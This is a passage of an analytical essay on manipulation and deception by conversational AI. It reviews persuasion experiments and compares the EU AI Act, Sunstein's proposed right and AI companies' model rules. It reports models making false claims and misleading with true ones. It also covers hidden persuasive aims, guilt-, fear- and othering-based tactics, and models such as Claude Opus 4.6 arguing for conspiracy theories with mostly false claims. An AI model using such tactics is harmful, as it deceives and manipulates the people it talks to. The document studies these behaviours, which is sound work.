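In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to AI models about 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

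This looks like rational persuasion, but the more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information in one test, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models may simply have become less accurate as they included more information.

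A count of false claims is an imperfect measure of deception. It includes honest errors, which are not deception on the traditional analysis, and it misses true statements chosen to mislead.

Another part of the experiment matters more for Gorin's and Klenk's accounts. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Klenk could call this manipulation even if every claim had been accurate, because the system chose replies for their predicted effect on opinion, whether or not they gave people good reasons. Noggle would need to know whether people's beliefs or emotions got worse, which a change of opinion doesn't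 show.

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

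The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

This resembles information overload, one of the political tricks Goodin catalogued. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people could examine them all. The participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up.

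But the result doesn't prove that the AI overwhelmed anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect. People also said they had learned more from the AI at full speed than from the slower version, but this is weak evidence because inaccurate claims were just as likely as accurate ones to make people feel they had learned a lot.

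Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. One could object to this concealment, but it was the same for everyone, so the experiments can't show how much difference it made.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

In *Artful Paltering*, human negotiators misled people with true statements. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can do the same. In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The researchers' automated fact-checking rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

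When the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, it raised people's belief in the theory by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. They then told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims it made for the theories fell from 22.8 per cent to 5.9 per cent, but the model still raised belief by 4.55 points.

Part of the reduction came from the conversations, about 15 per cent of the total, in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as when it was free to lie.

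The model still made some false claims, which might explain some of the effect. They probably don't explain all of it, because belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

This is deception on the wide definition if we attribute the researchers' aim to the model, since they told it to make people believe a theory that was usually false. Cohen's definition would also include true claims that implied a falsehood. The experiment is good evidence that a rule against false statements would not prevent deception. It isn't evidence of manipulation without deception, because the people the model persuaded usually became more confident of something false.

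In the same experiment, instructing the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, while leaving it about as good at arguing against them.

After each conversation in favour of a theory, participants had a second one in which an AI corrected the false claims. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief then fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction was itself a persuasive conversation with an AI, so the fall doesn't show what people would have concluded by themselves with all the facts and enough time. It might still suggest that they rejected the change in their beliefs once they were better informed, which is roughly the test in Tarsney's account.

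### Hidden aims and warnings

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

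On Susser and colleagues' account, only the secretly persuasive chatbot could have been manipulating people, and it had almost no effect. If we judged manipulation by the size of the effect, we would suspect the open conversation instead.

The experiment doesn't show that hiding an aim weakens persuasion, because the secretly persuasive chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy, while the other could discuss it for a whole conversation. A better test of concealment would give two groups the same arguments for the same length of time and tell only one group what the chatbot was trying to do.

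In the experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), everyone talked to an AI agent that was trying to change their beliefs, but some people also saw an interface that pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Those people moved 3.3 points towards the agent's goal on a 100-point scale, while the others moved 15.3 points.

One explanation is that the tactics worked only while people didn't notice them. They would then fail Breakey's "sunlight test", which requires that an influence can still work once the other person understands it. But a warning may also make people suspicious of good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the person's political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and people argued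 back more. The warning seems to have helped people keep a mistaken belief. A drop in influence after a warning is therefore not enough to show that the influence was manipulative.

*AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a report by the news agency UNN, describes a study in which 2,500 people consulted AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their views moved towards the AI's position, and telling them before or afterwards that it was biased made no difference. Disclosing an influence may therefore leave people just as easy to sway.

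### Counting guilt trips

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly by examining both how a model tried to influence people and whether it succeeded. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered questions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, and others read cards that favoured one side.

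The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics to achieve the goal. In the other, they gave it the goal without suggesting tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Another AI model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform, false promises and false urgency.

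At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was told not to deceive. Some of the tactics, such as false promises, are plainly deceptive. But the most common under both instructions were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means turning people against others. None of these has to involve a false statement, so an instruction not to deceive may fail to prevent a good deal of manipulation.

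The extra manipulation didn't necessarily change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with smaller changes of opinion, perhaps because they annoyed people or because the model used them mainly on people who were already resisting. Maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with larger changes.

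Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary persuasion could have caused some of the change. Their count of tactics is closer to what a rational-standards account needs, but it includes appeals to fear or guilt that Noggle would call counselling.

The table shows what each group of researchers measured and which proposed condition of manipulation the measure comes closest to.

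| Experiment | Main measures | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Change of opinion, number and accuracy of claims | False statements |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Change of opinion, donations, number and accuracy of claims | False statements |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a theory that is usually false, accuracy of claims | False statements and false beliefs |
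| Velez and colleagues | Change of opinion after hidden or open persuasion | Concealed aims |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Change of belief with and without a warning about tactics | Concealed tactics |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Use of eight tactics, change of belief and behaviour | Worse reasoning or emotions |

None of these measures shows whether people would have rejected the change after their own informed reflection. That may be the hardest condition to test, because researchers would have to give people plenty of time and balanced information after the conversation. Asking them again months later isn't enough, since they may have forgotten what the chatbot said.

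### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Since the Act lists manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives, a technique doesn't have to be deceptive to fall under the ban.

Using such a technique breaks the law only if it has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

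These requirements combine several of the philosophical accounts. The requirement about informed decisions resembles a rational-standards account, and the requirement about what people would otherwise have decided resembles Goodin's condition about their putative will. Goodin's condition has the problem that honest arguments also change decisions. The Act avoids this problem by also requiring that people's ability to make an informed decision be impaired.

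The words "or the effect" help the Act cover systems that nobody designed to manipulate, such as a sales chatbot that learned from its results to leave out a fee. The word "purposefully" seems to exclude such systems, but under the Act's preamble a provider doesn't have to intend the significant harm. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes prohibited manipulation from lawful persuasion, which it describes as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy.

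Article 5 also separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. A chatbot could break this ban without deceiving anyone, for example by finding out that large numbers confuse an elderly man and quoting accurate figures until he gives up and signs away his savings. The significant harm that the ban requires would be easy to show.

Significant harm would be much harder to show if a chatbot used guilt to get a million people to give two pounds each to a charity. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act, like the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They think developers should also look at the process, because a model's behaviour is what they can reliably observe before release, and because it may help predict the outcomes. They also count outcomes short of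 significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

A law may still have good reason to require serious harm. Regulators can't investigate every chatbot that makes somebody feel guilty, and without that requirement honest fundraisers would have to worry about every sad photograph. These are reasons to leave some manipulation unpunished, but they don't show that the guilt trips aren't manipulative.

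### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a more general protection in his 2025 book *Manipulation: What It Is, Why It's Bad, What to Do About It*: a right not to be manipulated. He thinks of manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He would begin with the worst cases, such as hidden terms that cost people money they never really agreed to spend.

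Sunstein doesn't limit manipulation to lying. A company could state a fee accurately on the ninth page of a contract because it knows hardly anyone reads that far. On the traditional analysis, this is deception only if the company wants customers to believe there is no fee. A right not to be manipulated could protect customers even if the company just hopes they never think about fees.

Open pressure fits this idea less well. The rival in "Off the Wagon" doesn't respect his colleague's capacity for reflective choice, but he doesn't trick her either. Sunstein's emphasis on trickery makes the right easier to enforce, because a court can ask what a company hid and what that cost the customer, but would find it much harder to decide how much nagging is too much.

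### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies also write rules for their own models, which can cover far more than a law could. In the December 2025 version of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It listed psychological manipulation as one way of steering people, alongside concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis.

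A model could break this rule while saying only true things, either by using them to mislead people or by manipulating their emotions. But the rule applies only when the model is pursuing its own agenda. A chatbot that manipulates customers because a company told it to is pursuing the company's agenda, so other rules would have to prevent this.

Anthropic treats deception and manipulation as separate failings in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should not create false impressions, even with technically true statements or selective emphasis. It should also influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant.

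This condition for emotional appeals is close to Noggle's ideal that emotions should suit the situation. It allows a chatbot to tell a smoker how frightened her children are, if they are, but not to exaggerate their fear. Anthropic also suggests asking whether Claude would be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, a test like Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test. As with people, the test works less well for open pressure, since a chatbot might be comfortable announcing that it will keep asking until the user agrees.

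The same distinction appears in much smaller sets of rules. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) instructed the AI agents that talked to participants not to "manipulate, deceive, or threaten" anyone. One example, an aggressive emotional appeal saying that people would deeply regret their choices, might contain no falsehood. The other was a false statement about a celebrity's opinion, which might involve no pressure.

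Written rules don't guarantee how a model behaves. In their last study, Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to argue for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 97 per cent of conversations, and 41 per cent of the claims it made in them were false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also usually complied, and more than 80 per cent of their claims were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory only 21 per cent of the time. It argued against the theory in most of the other conversations, and people ended up 14 points less convinced on average.

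The people reading Claude's arguments had not requested them, and they learned only afterwards that the chatbot had misled them. This weakens one possible defence of Claude, that Anthropic allows it to write one-sided arguments on request. Whether a model deceives or manipulates someone depends on what that person is entitled to expect, even if somebody else wrote the model's instructions.

The table compares the rules. It also includes *Truthful AI* (2021), a narrower proposal for standards that would stop AI systems from telling "egregious untruths".

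| Rule | Is manipulation separate from deception? | How could a system that says nothing false break it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | By impairing people's decisions or exploiting a vulnerability, if significant harm is likely |
| Sunstein's right | Yes, but it centres on trickery | By hiding a cost among accurate but confusing terms |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) | Yes, both are ways of steering people | By working on users' emotions or choosing facts to serve its own agenda |
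| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Yes | By exploiting a weakness, or by misleading with truths |
| *Truthful AI* | It covers only untruths | It could not |

### What a wider rule costs

*Truthful AI* limits its proposed standards to egregious untruths because nobody knows everything that is true. Any institution with the power to enforce truthfulness would make mistakes, and a government could use that power for propaganda or censorship. The limit leaves room for reasonable disagreement and unconventional theories.

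A rule against manipulation makes this problem worse. To enforce it, someone has to decide how frightened people should be of immigration or climate change, or how guilty they should feel about eating meat. Political opponents disagree about these questions even when they agree on the facts. This may be why the wider rules also set other requirements, such as significant harm, a hidden disadvantage, or the exploitation of a recognised weakness.

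Requiring disclosure avoids such judgments, but most American states don't require election campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI. Some campaigns now use AI agents to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Vector Political, a consulting firm, said it had sent more than 3 million messages and started over 35,000 conversations. Another company, Convos.ai, loads its agent with a campaign's speeches, press releases and website, and the agent discusses nothing else.

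A disclosure law would correct a voter's false belief that she is talking to a volunteer. The campaign could still leave things out of its material without breaking that law or a truthfulness rule, as long as everything it included was true. Both rules would also allow the agent to notice that she feels guilty about not voting last time and bring it up in every message.
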